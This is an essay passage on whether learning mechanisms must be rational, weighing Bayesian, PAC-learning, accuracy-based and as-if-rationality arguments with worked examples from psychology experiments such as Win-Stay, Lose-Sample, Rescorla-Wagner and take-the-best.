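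If "hypothesis testing" means only stating a hypothesis and checking it, as scientists do, plenty of learning happens without it. If it means any process that takes in data and produces a generalisation, then all learning may well be hypothesis testing, but this only restates Stich's first assumption and leaves open whether the steps are rational.

Jon Doyle was more open about choosing a definition in *On Rationality and Learning* (1988). He proposed that learning means interpreting experience by making rational changes to one's mental state, where a rational change is the one with the highest expected benefit, given the learner's beliefs and preferences. On this definition, memorising the shape of the 20,000th leaf one sees is not learning, because it wastes memory. But Doyle pointed out that this kind of rationality depends on which change the learner makes, not how she comes to make it.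 She need not calculate what is rational, so the steps might be nothing like reasoning even if learning is rational by definition.

One can also accept Fodor's first premise and reject his conclusion. Deigan (2021), in *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, questions the assumption that anyone who thinks a thought must have had the ability to think it. A student who draws a ball at random from a bag of 10,000 may happen to draw number 58 without having had the ability to draw that number. Many cognitive scientists believe that people approximate Bayesian updating by generating hypotheses partly at random and spending more time on the ones that fit better. Such a learner might happen to generate a hypothesis about doorknobs before she could think about doorknobs at will, and gain that ability because the hypothesis fit well. This is a plausible way for concept learning to be rational,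 but it gives no reason to think that concept learning must be rational.

Fodor's final view helps Stich. If the last step in acquiring a concept is neurological, and people still reliably acquire DOORKNOB from experience with doorknobs, then a process can fit a mind to its surroundings without any inference in that step. A concept on its own is neither true nor false, so acquiring one is not quite the same as reaching a correct answer. But it is close enough that Fodor could not also hold that only reasoning produces such a fit.

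### Information has to come from somewhere

In *Searching for Bayes-Structure* (2008), now on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky makes an argument that uses mutual information and doesn't depend on the word "learning". Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Ten bits of mutual information are enough to pick out one of 1,024 equally likely possibilities.

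Suppose a mind begins with no information about some part of the world and later has ten bits. Yudkowsky argues that it must have encountered some evidence in between and moved in the direction Bayes' rule requires, at least some of the time and however inefficiently. Otherwise the information would have come from nothing, which he thinks would break the second law of thermodynamics. Just as someone who saw a wheel turning with no visible power supply would look for a hidden battery, someone who finds a mind with true beliefs should look for a hidden Bayesian process. He concludes that every part of a mind that helps it find the truth must have some Bayesian structure, though one might see this only by considering the part together with the processes around it.

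He is surely right that the information must come from somewhere, because lucky guesses don't continue for long. But information isn't enough for truth. A weathervane mounted backwards carries as much information about the wind as a correct one, yet it always points the wrong way. To be right, a mind's beliefs must depend on the world in a way that makes them match it.

This is a condition on inputs and outputs, and the "water" child meets it. Suppose that everyone in her country has the same learning device, and that the word for "water" begins with a vowel in half the villages and with a consonant in the rest. The elders in the vowel villages all use the verb rule, and the elders elsewhere all use the second-word rule. The first sound of the word then carries one bit of information about the elders' grammar, which is enough for a child to choose between the two rules. A visiting linguist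 who knew how the villagers' devices worked would treat the sound as evidence too. An initial vowel has a probability of 1 under the verb rule and 0 under the second-word rule, so after hearing one she would be certain of the verb rule.

The child's answers therefore change exactly as Bayes' rule requires. But she knows nothing about her elders' devices, and she would rely on the same sound even in a country where it meant nothing. Yudkowsky can call her device Bayesian and Stich can call it irrational even if they agree about everything that happens in the village.

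### Updating without a mind

Evolution is probably the best example for Yudkowsky's side. Suppose that a population contains three types of animal, which differ from birth in how they react to red berries. Fitness here means the average number of surviving offspring. If offspring take after their parents, the replicator equation gives each type's share of the next generation:

new share = old share × fitness ÷ average fitness of the population

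| Type | Old share | Fitness | Share × fitness | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eats red berries freely | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| Eats a few | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.32 |
| Never eats them | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.42 |

The average fitness is 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.9, and dividing each product by 1.9 gives the last column. This is Bayes' rule with different labels. The old share corresponds to the prior, fitness to the probability of the data given the hypothesis, and average fitness to P(d). A Bayesian with priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on three hypotheses, under which the probabilities of the data were in the ratio 1 to 2 to 4, would get the same three numbers. After another generation with the same fitnesses, the shares would be about 0.10, 0.24 and 0.65.

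Each animal in this population was born with a fixed reaction to red berries and has not updated anything. The population acquired the information about poison because other animals died. Yudkowsky is right that this happened through a process with the form of Bayes' rule, but the process took place in the population over generations, not inside any single animal.

The same arithmetic can also lead away from the truth, because fitness measures offspring rather than accuracy. A population of Garcia's rats could update perfectly towards an aversion that is usually mistaken.

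So Yudkowsky's argument shows that correct answers must depend on evidence at some point, which may have been long before the learner was born, but not that the learner weighs evidence now. Yudkowsky himself says that knowing a kind of thinking is Bayesian is little use unless one can also see how.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020) presses this point in *Against strong bayesianism*. His target is the view that Bayes' rule defines an ideal of rationality that helps us understand lesser minds, and he begins with Blockhead, an imaginary machine that the philosopher Ned Block devised. Blockhead consists of an enormous table that lists a response to every possible series of inputs. Ngo imagines a version that comes with the best possible action for anything that could happen in the next million years. It would behave like a perfect reasoner for all that time, but it would only be looking things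 up. Yudkowsky could reply that whoever filled in the table needed evidence to do it. That is true, but it again puts the reasoning outside the machine that gives the answers. (Whether a capable agent must at least contain a model of its surroundings is a separate question, on which there are theorems.)

Ngo suspects that the ideal Bayesian is likewise a different kind of thing from a human thinker, rather than a better version of one. It would have to consider every way the universe could be and work out how each would unfold. He illustrates this with a dialogue in which Alice takes the ideal literally. She proposes to consider every sceptical hypothesis she can think of, calculate her probabilities to as many digits as possible, and stop testing her ideas by making predictions, since an ideal Bayesian gains nothing by predicting in advance. Bob, who recommended Bayesianism to her, advises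 against each proposal. Ngo concludes that Bob's good advice, such as starting from how common something is, would be just as good without the ideal.

Some of his readers defended the ideal. One compared it to the Carnot engine, a theoretical heat engine with the greatest possible efficiency. Its equations are useful for designing a better car engine, even though writing them on an existing one won't improve it. Another had worked on a large company's spelling and grammar checker, and realised that its code, scattered over many files, amounted to multiplying a prior by evidence. Nobody there knew this any more. Two numbers in the formula differed for no good reason, and the reader found that the team had been testing the program partly on the data they had used to tune it. Fixing this improved the program.

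The search that Yudkowsky recommends succeeded with the grammar checker, and Ngo is too quick to say that the ideal adds nothing. But the reader found the Bayesian structure by reading the code, and could not have inferred it from the program's good results. The ideal also assumes unlimited computing power, which real learners don't have.

### Rules that no other rule beats

In 1984, Leslie Valiant introduced a theory of learning that doesn't use priors. It assumes that the right rule belongs to some limited set, but assigns no probabilities to the rules in it. Computer scientists can use the theory to work out how many examples a learner needs to be fairly sure of doing well, whichever rule is right. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 15*, recommends it as an antidote to thinking that Bayes' rule is the only way to understand learning.

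Suppose there are 1,000 possible rules, one of which is always right, and the learner sees 100 examples drawn at random from the cases she will face later. She throws out every rule that gets an example wrong. A rule that is wrong in more than 10 percent of cases has less than a 0.9¹⁰⁰ chance of surviving, or about 3 in 100,000. Even with nearly 1,000 such rules, the chance that any of them survives is below 3 percent. So the learner can choose whichever surviving rule comes first in alphabetical order and be at least 97 percent sure that it is right in at least 90 percent of cases.

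Discarding rules that conflict with the evidence is rational, and it accounts for most of the mechanism's success here. Alphabetical order is not a sensible basis for choosing between the remaining rules, but it does no harm in this case. A Bayesian could still point out that someone who assigned slightly higher prior probabilities to rules earlier in the alphabet would find the same surviving rule the most probable.

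The statistician Abraham Wald proved a much more general result of this kind in the 1940s. His complete class theorem concerns decision rules, which specify what to do for each observation one might make. One rule dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. Wald showed that, under fairly mild conditions, every admissible rule is either one that a Bayesian with some prior might follow or a limit of such rules.

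The berries from the last section are a small example. The learner sees somebody eat red ones and watches whether he falls ill, which again has a chance of 0.8 if they are poisonous and 0.1 if they are safe. She then decides which kind to avoid. Apart from choosing at random, she has four possible rules, and the table shows the chance that each leads her to avoid the wrong kind.

| Rule | If red is poisonous | If white is poisonous |
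|---|---|---|
| Avoid red if he is ill, white if he is well | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Avoid white if he is ill, red if he is well | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Always avoid red | 0 | 1 |
| Always avoid white | 1 | 0 |

Following the evidence dominates going against it, because it leads to fewer mistakes in both columns. When the answer is a fact of nature, this is a real objection to a learner who counts evidence the wrong way round. But following the evidence does not dominate always avoiding red, which never fails where red is poisonous. Wald's theorem implies that some Bayesians would always avoid red, and these are the ones who gave "red is poisonous" a prior above about 0.82. One healthy berry-eater would not change their decision.

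The "water" child also always avoids red if her language has a vowel in the right place. Her rule is admissible, although she has no prior and ignores the man who ate the berries. Over many valleys she will still be wrong half the time, compared with 15 percent for someone who follows the evidence. A rule can therefore satisfy the theorem even if the method behind it is ridiculous and its results are poor. A reader commented on Aaronson's lecture that admissible rules are always roughly Bayesian, but that nobody has to use Bayesian reasoning to find one. When another reader called Bayesian rules optimal, Aaronson answered that they are optimal within the assumptions of Bayesianism.

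### The accuracy argument

Philosophers have used a similar argument to defend coherence in credences, which are degrees of belief from 0 to 1. The philosopher James Joyce gave the best-known version in 1998. A common way to score credences is by squared error, which means squaring the difference between each credence and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, and adding up the squares. A lower score is better.

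Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.9 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.2 that it won't. These credences are incoherent because they should add to 1. If it rains, she scores (1 − 0.9)² + (0 − 0.2)² = 0.05. If it stays dry, she scores (0 − 0.9)² + (1 − 0.2)² = 1.45. If she took 0.05 off each credence, she would have 0.85 and 0.15, which are coherent.

| Credences in rain and no rain | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry |
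|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.05 | 1.45 |
| 0.85 and 0.15 | 0.045 | 1.445 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The coherent pair does better by 0.005 in both cases, so she could know before seeing the weather that it would be more accurate than her own. When accuracy is measured by squared error, every incoherent pair can be improved on in this way. On a graph with one credence on each axis, the coherent pairs form a straight line between the two possible truths, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Moving from a point off the line to the nearest point on it reduces the distance to both ends. The same is true with more than two statements, and no coherent set of credences is less accurate than another set in every case.

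A critic can object to the choice of score. If one adds up the plain differences without squaring them, the forecaster and her coherent rival both score 0.3 if it rains and 1.7 if it doesn't, so coherence gives no advantage. Defenders of the argument reply that plain differences are a bad measure because they reward exaggeration. Someone whose credence in rain is 0.7 expects an error of 0.42 if she reports 0.7, but only 0.3 if she reports 1. With squared error, she expects the lowest error if she reports her actual credence. This seems a good reason to prefer squared error, or another measure with the same property, but it is a further assumption that the critic can reject.

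Even with squared error, the argument shows only that for each incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is sure to score better. It does not show that every coherent set scores better, or that incoherent people are inaccurate. If it rains, the incoherent forecaster has an error of 0.05, while someone with coherent credences of 0.5 and 0.5 has an error of 0.5. She will beat that person on average anywhere that it rains on more than about 68 percent of days. The argument also applies regardless of how anyone arrived at their credences, so a device with absurd steps and coherent outputs would pass.

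In a place where it rains nine days in ten, the incoherent forecaster's average score would be 0.19, compared with 0.5 for the person who always says 0.5 and 0.5. Expecting rain improves her score by 0.31 a day, and becoming coherent would improve it by another 0.005.

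## The view that rationality lies in what is computed, not in the steps

Proponents of the accuracy argument judge a forecaster by the credences she ends up with, however she reached them. Many cognitive scientists similarly call learning rational if it gives the answers that good reasoning would have given, even if the steps inside the learner look nothing like reasoning. Both sides of the dispute could then be right, since Stich's claim was about the steps and most of the arguments against him are about the results.

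### The problem and the procedure

The vision scientist David Marr drew the distinction in his book *Vision* (1982). He thought that any system that processes information needs explaining at three levels. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why that is the right problem to solve, the algorithmic level covers the steps it goes through, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. Marr's example was a cash register. It adds prices, and addition is right for a shop because a bill should be the same whatever order the goods come in. One register might add digit by digit and carry, as children do at school, while another might convert the prices to binary first. The name "computational level" is confusing because a description at this level leaves out how the system computes anything. The two pocket calculators in Stich's reply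 to Sampson are the same at the computational level but could differ at the other two.

A process is as-if rational if its outputs match those of rational inference, whatever its steps are. In 1990 the psychologist John Anderson turned this idea into a research method called rational analysis, which doesn't require examining what happens inside the head. Reijula lists the method's six steps in *How could a rational analysis model explain?* The researcher specifies the goal, describes the environment, makes a few assumptions about the limits on computing, works out the best possible behaviour, compares it with what people do, and then refines the theory and repeats the process.

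The method's best-known success concerns a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. People must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Fewer than one person in ten gets this right, and many choose A and 4.

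Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued that these people are answering a different question sensibly. They want to know whether vowels make even numbers more likely or have nothing to do with them, and they want to learn as much as possible from each card. Oaksford and Chater assumed that the things people make rules about are usually rare. In their model, 22 percent of cards have a vowel, 27 percent have an even number, and a vowel has an even number behind it 90 percent of the time if the two are connected. If these overall percentages are the same whether or not there is a connection, and both possibilities start at 0.5, one can calculate how much each card should reduce a person's uncertainty:

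| Card | Expected information |
|---|---|
| Vowel (A) | 0.32 bits |
| Even number (4) | 0.20 bits |
| Odd number (7) | 0.07 bits |
| Consonant (K) | 0.04 bits |

Many people choose the two most useful cards. Hardly anyone could calculate in their head how useful each card is, and Oaksford and Chater's explanation doesn't require them to.

### Learning from surprise

A much simpler process can also give a respectable answer. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule in 1972 to explain how animals learn that one thing predicts another:

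new V = old V + α × (r − total V)

V is the strength of the association between a cue and an outcome. The value of r is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Total V, the learner's prediction, is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present. The difference in brackets is the surprise, and α, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much each surprise changes the association.

The earlier theory was that animals associate things that occur together. According to *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, Rescorla and Wagner's main insight was that the change in an association depends on what all the cues present jointly predict. If a rat already expects a shock when a light comes on, and a tone then starts to accompany the light, the rat learns very little about the tone because the shock is no surprise.

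Suppose that a toddler has a toy that lights up 80 percent of the time when she presses its button and 30 percent of the time when she doesn't. There are two cues, the button and the toy itself, which is always there. When she isn't pressing the button, only the toy's strength changes. It goes up whenever the light comes on and down whenever it doesn't, and it stops drifting when the average surprise is zero:

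0.3 − V(toy) = 0, so V(toy) = 0.3

When she presses the button, both cues are present:

0.8 − (V(toy) + V(button)) = 0, so V(button) = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5

The strengths will keep moving slightly around these values, and will move less if α is small. *Context and Time in Causal Learning* describes the standard normative measure of such a relationship, which psychologists call ΔP. It is the probability of the outcome with the action minus the probability without it, and here it is also 0.8 − 0.3, or 0.5. The toddler's associations have settled around this value only through small corrections after each surprise, without her counting anything or comparing two probabilities.

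This is probably the clearest case of as-if rationality, but it depends on the learning rates and on what counts as the right answer. Rescorla and Wagner allowed for animals that learn faster when an outcome occurs than when it does not. If the toddler learns twice as fast from a light as from no light, the value learned for the button settles at about 0.43. The psychologist Patricia Cheng argued in 1997 that the button can make a difference only when the toy would not have lit up anyway, which is 70 percent of the time. On her measure, the button's power is 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.71. The toddler's 0.5 is correct if the question is how much more often the toy lights up, but too low if the question is how often the button works.

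She also differs from a Bayesian in how she reaches her answers. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* interprets the rule by supposing the animal assumes that the true strengths start near zero and drift at random, and that each outcome is a noisy sum of them. A Bayesian with these assumptions would use a Kalman filter, which engineers use to track moving objects. Like the rule, it corrects estimates in response to surprise, but the corrections shrink as the learner becomes more certain. Rescorla and Wagner's learner has no measure of certainty, so after a thousand presses she will react to one failure as strongly as a beginner with the same expectations.

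### One hypothesis at a time

Bonawitz, Denison and colleagues (2014), in *Win-Stay, Lose-Sample*, studied a procedure that looks more like guessing. The learner holds a single hypothesis and keeps it for as long as it fits what she sees. When it fails, she draws another at random from the posterior, which is the set of probabilities that Bayes' rule gives after the evidence is in. (Some psychologists think that children learn the meanings of words in a similar way, with one guess at a time.)

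Suppose there are 100 learners and four equally likely hypotheses, A, B, C and D, with 25 learners holding each. They all then see evidence that refutes D, so Bayes' rule gives A, B and C a probability of one third each. The 75 learners who hold A, B or C keep their hypotheses. The 25 who held D draw again from the remaining three, and about 8.3 of them move to each. Each surviving hypothesis now has about 33.3 of the 100 learners, which matches Bayes' rule. But no individual learner has followed the rule. Each holds one hypothesis and gives no weight to the others, and three quarters of them did not respond to the evidence at all.

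The procedure also works when evidence is uncertain. Bonawitz and colleagues used a machine that red blocks set off 5 times in 6, green blocks 3 times in 6 and blue blocks once in 6. Suppose a block has lost its coloured sleeve and 90 people guess its colour, 30 for each colour. The block then sets off the machine. Each person keeps her guess with a probability equal to the chance that a block of that colour would set off the machine, and otherwise draws a new guess.

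| Guess | Before | Keep their guess | Arrive by redrawing | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Green | 30 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Blue | 30 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The last column has the proportions 5 to 3 to 1, which match the posterior odds. They match because the number who keep a guess and the number who arrive at it by redrawing are both proportional to the guess's prior multiplied by the probability of the evidence given that guess, so their total is too.

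In their first experiment, 36 four- and five-year-olds and 60 undergraduates predicted which red and yellow blocks would light up when they touched. There were 16 possible patterns. Everyone then saw a red block touch a yellow one, which ruled out 12 of the patterns, and predicted again. The share of people who chose each pattern closely matched the probabilities given by Bayes' rule, with a correlation of 0.92 for children and 0.97 for adults. But people tended to keep their first guess if the demonstration did not rule it out. Only 2 of the 15 children in this position changed their guess, whereas about 6 would have if each had drawn afresh from the posterior. Among adults, 3 out of 20 changed, compared with about 12 expected from fresh draws.

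The second experiment used the machine and the block without its sleeve. Forty preschoolers and 60 adults guessed the block's colour, then four times saw what it did and guessed again. Each group as a whole again roughly followed Bayes' rule. The adults' individual changes fitted Win-Stay, Lose-Sample much better than fresh draws. The children's fitted fresh draws better, though neither procedure described them well. Bonawitz and colleagues suspected that children who hear the same adult ask the same question five times conclude that their answer must be wrong, so they repeated the experiment with 40 other children and a new adult for every trial. This time the children's changes fitted Win-Stay, Lose-Sample better. The third experiment could have contradicted the researchers' explanation, so its result makes that explanation more convincing than if they had offered it afterwards without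 testing it.

The procedure may leave the difficult part to the redrawing, since a learner who can draw from the posterior seems to have done the Bayesian calculation already. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure needs such draws, but they also tested versions without them. Twenty adults watched a block set off the machine eight times, fail twice and then succeed twice more. A version that redrew using only the last two observations had almost no correlation with people's guesses (0.05). One that redrew from the original prior did better (0.72), but the full version did best (0.91). So the redrawing has to take account of everything the learner has seen.

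Even the full version did not describe these adults very accurately. Bonawitz and colleagues measured their starting guesses as 17 percent red, 75 percent green and 8 percent blue. Under Bayes' rule, with those starting guesses, the probability of red should have dropped to about 0.6 after the two failures, but more than 90 percent of people still said red.

A learner can draw from the posterior without using Bayes' formula, though. When evidence simply refutes hypotheses, she can pick one at random according to her prior, check it against what she remembers, and pick again if it fails. This is Sampson's learner with the memory and preliminary test that Stich gave it. When the evidence is uncertain, she can keep each candidate with a probability equal to the chance it gave to everything she has seen. But after the eight successes and two failures, she would on average go through more than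 500 candidates before keeping one. Other methods, such as making small changes to the current hypothesis, are quicker.

None of these is much like the "water" child's device. A learner who rejects a hypothesis because it conflicts with the evidence is following a rule that Stich himself gives as an example of a normative rule of inference. Win-Stay, Lose-Sample therefore shows that a learner can do without probabilities in her head, but not that she can do without acceptable steps.

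### When thinking takes time

Even when a population's guesses match the posterior, each person in it would be right more often by picking the most probable colour. After the block sets off the machine once, someone who always says "red" has a 56 percent chance (5/9) of being right, while someone who draws her guess from the posterior has only a 43 percent chance (the sum of the squares of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9).

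Michael Mozer and two colleagues made a related objection in 2008. They had found that some apparently Bayesian judgements could come from people who each considered only two samples. They would have counted this as a form of Bayesian inference if the judgements had required 20 samples per person, but they thought that using only two was different in kind.

Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) replied in *One and Done?* that two samples, or even one, may be the best number if each takes time. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between two options, one of which has a 0.8 probability of being right. If she draws one sample and acts on it, she is right 68 percent of the time. If she draws five and goes with the majority, she is right about 77 percent of the time. If each sample takes one second and each action takes ten, she will make about 223 correct choices an hour with one sample per choice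 and only 184 with five. If each action takes a minute instead, five samples are better, with 42 correct choices an hour compared with 40.

Psychologists call this approach resource rationality, and Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths have applied it to many apparent errors, including anchoring. People who have just thought of a number tend to give estimates too close to it, as though they had started there and not moved far enough. Lieder and Griffiths think that each adjustment takes effort, and that people sensibly stop when a further adjustment would take more effort than the extra accuracy is worth.

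This changes the as-if view because it judges the procedure as well as the answers. A learner with unlimited time should use a different procedure from one in a hurry. But the person in the example need not have worked out how many samples to draw, which would take her longer than making the choices. Presumably evolution or experience has given her a habit that suits her usual circumstances. If so, the procedure is good for her to have, even though she has no reason in mind for stopping where she does.

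### Deciding on one cue

Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein went further in 1996 with take-the-best, a rule that ignores most of the evidence by design. Someone judging which of two German cities is larger might use cues such as whether each has a university or a team in the top football league. Take-the-best ranks the cues by how often each gives the right answer when it favours one of the cities. It then checks them in order, chooses the city favoured by the first cue that distinguishes between the two, and ignores the remaining cues.

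Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran a contest on the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 people, using nine cues and simulated contestants who knew varying amounts about the cities. Take-the-best chose the larger city about 66 percent of the time on average, as did multiple regression, the usual statistical method, which weights every cue and adds them up. The worst of the rival methods was right about 62 percent of the time. However, the cue order and the regression weights both came from the full set of cities, so the contest did not test how well either method learns from a sample.

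Jean Czerlinski joined them for that test in 1999. They used 20 data sets on subjects from house prices to school drop-out rates, and worked out the rules from half of each set. On the half used for learning, regression was right 77 percent of the time and take-the-best 75 percent. On the other half, take-the-best was right 71 percent of the time and regression 68 percent. Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 cues, while regression used all the available cues, an average of 7.7.

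The usual explanation of how ignoring evidence can help is that a learner makes two kinds of error. Bias, in the statistical sense, is how far the average of her estimates is from the truth. Variance is how much her estimates vary from one sample to another. The average squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance. A flexible method such as regression has little bias, but with few examples it fits chance features of the sample. A rigid method is wrong in the same way every time, but its average error may be smaller.

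Suppose the true weight of a cue is 3. One learner relies entirely on her sample, and her estimates have a variance of 4. Another ignores his sample and always answers 2. A third takes the best possible average of their estimates. If they get ten times as much data, the variance of the first learner's estimates falls to 0.4.

| Learner | Average squared error, small sample | With ten times as much data |
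|---|---|---|
| Trusts the sample | 4 | 0.4 |
| Always says 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Best average of the two | 0.8 | 0.29 |

The rigid learner does better than the flexible one when data is scarce and worse when data is plentiful. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) found the same pattern when they reanalyzed the data on house prices in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*. Take-the-best did better after 20 examples, and regression did better after 100.

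Parpart and colleagues base their main argument on the bottom row of the table. Regression in effect has no prior, so beating it does not show that ignoring evidence is a good idea. They built Bayesian models with a prior of variable strength. The models give the same answers as regression when the strength is zero and turn into simple rules as it increases without limit.

The clearest example is tallying, a rule that counts the cues on each side and chooses the side with more. Under its prior, every cue points in a known direction but has a weight close to zero. Strengthening this prior shrinks all the weights and moves the ratios between them towards 1. In the limit every cue counts equally, as in tallying. For take-the-best, the prior affects what the model learns about overlap between cues. A football team's league position and its number of goals largely reflect the same thing, and regression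 adjusts for this. An infinitely strong prior removes the adjustment, so each cue has the weight it would have on its own. The model then decides by whichever cue gives the strongest signal.

Parpart and colleagues tested the models on the same 20 data sets, and a prior of intermediate strength did better than the simple rule on all of them. *Robust priors for regularized regression* describes a practical way to use this result, by fitting take-the-best or tallying first and then pulling the regression weights towards that rule's answer.

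These results show convincingly that take-the-best succeeds because its rigid assumptions are close enough to the truth in many settings, not because ignoring evidence is good in itself. But some intermediate strength can always look best in hindsight, and a learner would have to find out which strength to use. She could do that by holding back some of her data and testing on it, though this would take more work.

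Parpart and colleagues proved that two very different procedures give the same answers, but this doesn't make take-the-best a form of reasoning either. A person who uses it need not believe that cues never overlap, and an infinitely strong prior is not much like a belief, since no evidence could change it. The step of deciding by the strongest signal is a separate rule that they added to the model, not a consequence of the prior.

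### Can any bias be a prior?

A critic can object that the as-if view cannot be proven wrong, because any bias can be called a prior and any shortcut an approximation. If even an infinitely strong prior is acceptable, it is hard to see what would be unacceptable.

The critic is right about a single judgement, because some prior makes any answer short of complete certainty correct. The passenger on the train heard a stranger use a dialect word that is four times as common among northerners. If another passenger hears it and thinks there is a 0.3 probability that the stranger comes from the north, a psychologist can work backwards and say that he must have started with a prior of about 0.10. If he had said 0.9, his prior would have been about 0.69.

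Bowers and Davis, in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, found researchers doing something similar in practice. Objects seem to move more slowly at low contrast, as in fog. Yair Weiss and two colleagues explained this with a prior that most things move slowly, which has more influence when the view is poor. They admitted they had no direct evidence for the prior. Other researchers then found that fast objects often seem faster at low contrast. Two defenders of the theory replied that it could also fit this finding if the prior rose at high speeds.

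Bowers and Davis give a similar account of work on reading. In Dennis Norris's model, a word's prior was originally based on how common the word is. People also recognise words faster if they learned them early in life, and Norris suggested that the prior could reflect this too. When a brief flash of "table" helped people recognise "TABLE", he and a colleague attributed this to a temporary rise in the word's prior.

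Modellers can also adjust their assumptions about what people want. Goalkeepers stop more penalties if they wait to see where the ball goes, but they nearly always jump early. Michael Bar-Eli and his colleagues suggested that a goalkeeper feels worse about conceding a goal if he stood still. That is plausible, but if goalkeepers did wait, a modeller could just as easily call that optimal.

The problem persists even when people's judgments seem to be the opposite of what Bayes' rule implies. When someone lifts a large box and a small box of equal weight, the small one feels heavier. Large things usually weigh more, so a prior should make the large box feel heavier. Researchers often gave this as an example of anti-Bayesian perception, until Megan Peters and two colleagues showed in 2016 that a Bayesian model could reproduce it with hypotheses about the boxes' densities. Their explanation may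 be right, but it is hard to think of an illusion that no such model could reproduce.

Matt Jones and Bradley Love, who later worked with Parpart, complained in 2011 that many Bayesian models describe the environment and the best response to it but have no parts that correspond to anything in the mind. They compared this to behaviourism, the school of psychology that tried to explain behaviour without mentioning mental processes. The optimal response to an environment explains people's behaviour only if there is some reason to think that people respond optimally, and Reijula finds the general reasons weak. For example, natural selection favours animals that do better than their rivals, which they can do without behaving optimally.

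In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) replied that Bowers and Davis had misunderstood what the models are for and had not compared them with any specific alternative. *Is That What Bayesians Believe?* (Bowers and Davis, 2012) summarises the reply as saying that researchers rarely claim people are close to optimal, and that few if any think the brain carries out Bayesian calculations. On this account, the models are tools for explaining why people behave as they do.

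This reply is a reasonable defence of the models, because a tool can be useful without being true. But it gives up most of what made the as-if view interesting. If a Bayesian model is only a standard of comparison, how closely people match it shows how well they did at that task, but not whether learning is rational in general. The reply is also a little surprising from Chater, who had written with two colleagues in 2006 that human thinking in its core areas seemed increasingly likely to be near-optimal.

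Bowers and Davis say a stronger theory would have to claim that the mind stores priors as probabilities, estimates how probable the evidence is under a hypothesis, multiplies the two, and does this for at least some of the alternative hypotheses. This is a claim about steps that could be false, and the as-if view was supposed to make it unnecessary.

### Fixing the prior first

The as-if view can be tested without looking at the steps, because a psychologist who has used her one free number to fit one judgement can't change it to fit the next. If the second passenger's prior was 0.10 and he said 0.3 after hearing the word once, he should say about 0.63 after hearing it again in an independent conversation. If he says 0.35, no prior fits both answers. The psychologist could still explain the mismatch by suggesting that he had his own idea of how northerners talk, so she needs to settle that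 beforehand too, by asking him or showing him the figures.

Bonawitz and colleagues used people's first guesses about the block as the prior, and took the probabilities from the demonstrations with coloured blocks. They also chose all these numbers afterwards to get the best fit. In the second experiment, this raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.86 for children and from 0.76 to 0.85 for adults. In the third, it rose from 0.67 to 0.87. The lower correlations are still fairly good, and they are the ones that count as evidence, because one can't tell from the higher ones alone how much of the match came from the fitting.

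Resource rationality also needs independent evidence for the computational costs it assumes. If a psychologist finds that people draw one sample and concludes that sampling must take a lot of time or effort, she hasn't tested that explanation. She could test it by measuring how long a sample takes, raising the penalty for mistakes, and predicting how many more samples people will draw.

Reijula recommends changing the environment and seeing whether behaviour changes as the model predicts. Oaksford and Chater's explanation of the card puzzle can be tested this way because it depends on vowels and even numbers being rare. If 70 percent of cards had a vowel and 75 percent an even number, the 7 would be worth about 0.13 bits and the 4 only 0.02, so people should choose the 7 more often than the 4. Researchers have run such experiments with different percentages, but Reijula considers the results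 inconclusive. He also cites Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who argued in 2013 that Bayesian modellers tend to report the tasks that people do well and leave out the others. Some of the modellers published a reply in 2015.

A comparison with other theories is also necessary, because someone who follows a good rule of thumb will give many of the same answers as a Bayesian. Only the cases where their answers differ can favour either theory. Researchers face the same difficulty when they compare the outputs of trained neural networks with Bayes' rule.

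One of the better tests is a 2006 experiment, described by Vul and colleagues, in which Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people to predict a total from part of it, such as how long a cake will bake if it has already been in the oven for 45 minutes. Other questions were about the length of poems, the takings of films and the reigns of pharaohs. The prior in each case came from real records, so the researchers could not adjust it to suit the answers. The distributions also have different shapes, so the right way to predict differs too. Most films last about two hours, so a film that has been running for half an hour will probably last about two hours in total. But the takings of films vary enormously, and the best guess is some multiple of what a film has earned so far.

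The typical answer was close to the Bayesian one for most of the questions. The same people made the right kind of prediction for several different distributions, which is much harder to dismiss than a single match. But individual answers varied around the typical one, roughly as widely as real baking times do. These results helped lead Mozer and his colleagues to their estimate of two samples per person, so each participant may have done little more than recall the baking times of one or two cakes.

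## What rational rules cost a learner that must compute

The researchers who calculated the Bayesian predictions about cakes and films could take as long as they liked. A brain or a computer has to work out its answers step by step, and a rule that would be harmless to an ideal reasoner can hinder such a learner's search for the truth. Since the 1960s, mathematicians and philosophers have proved several such results. These bear directly on Stich's claim because, in some of them, a mechanism can reach the right answer only by breaking a rule that most scientists would accept.

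### Settling on the right answer

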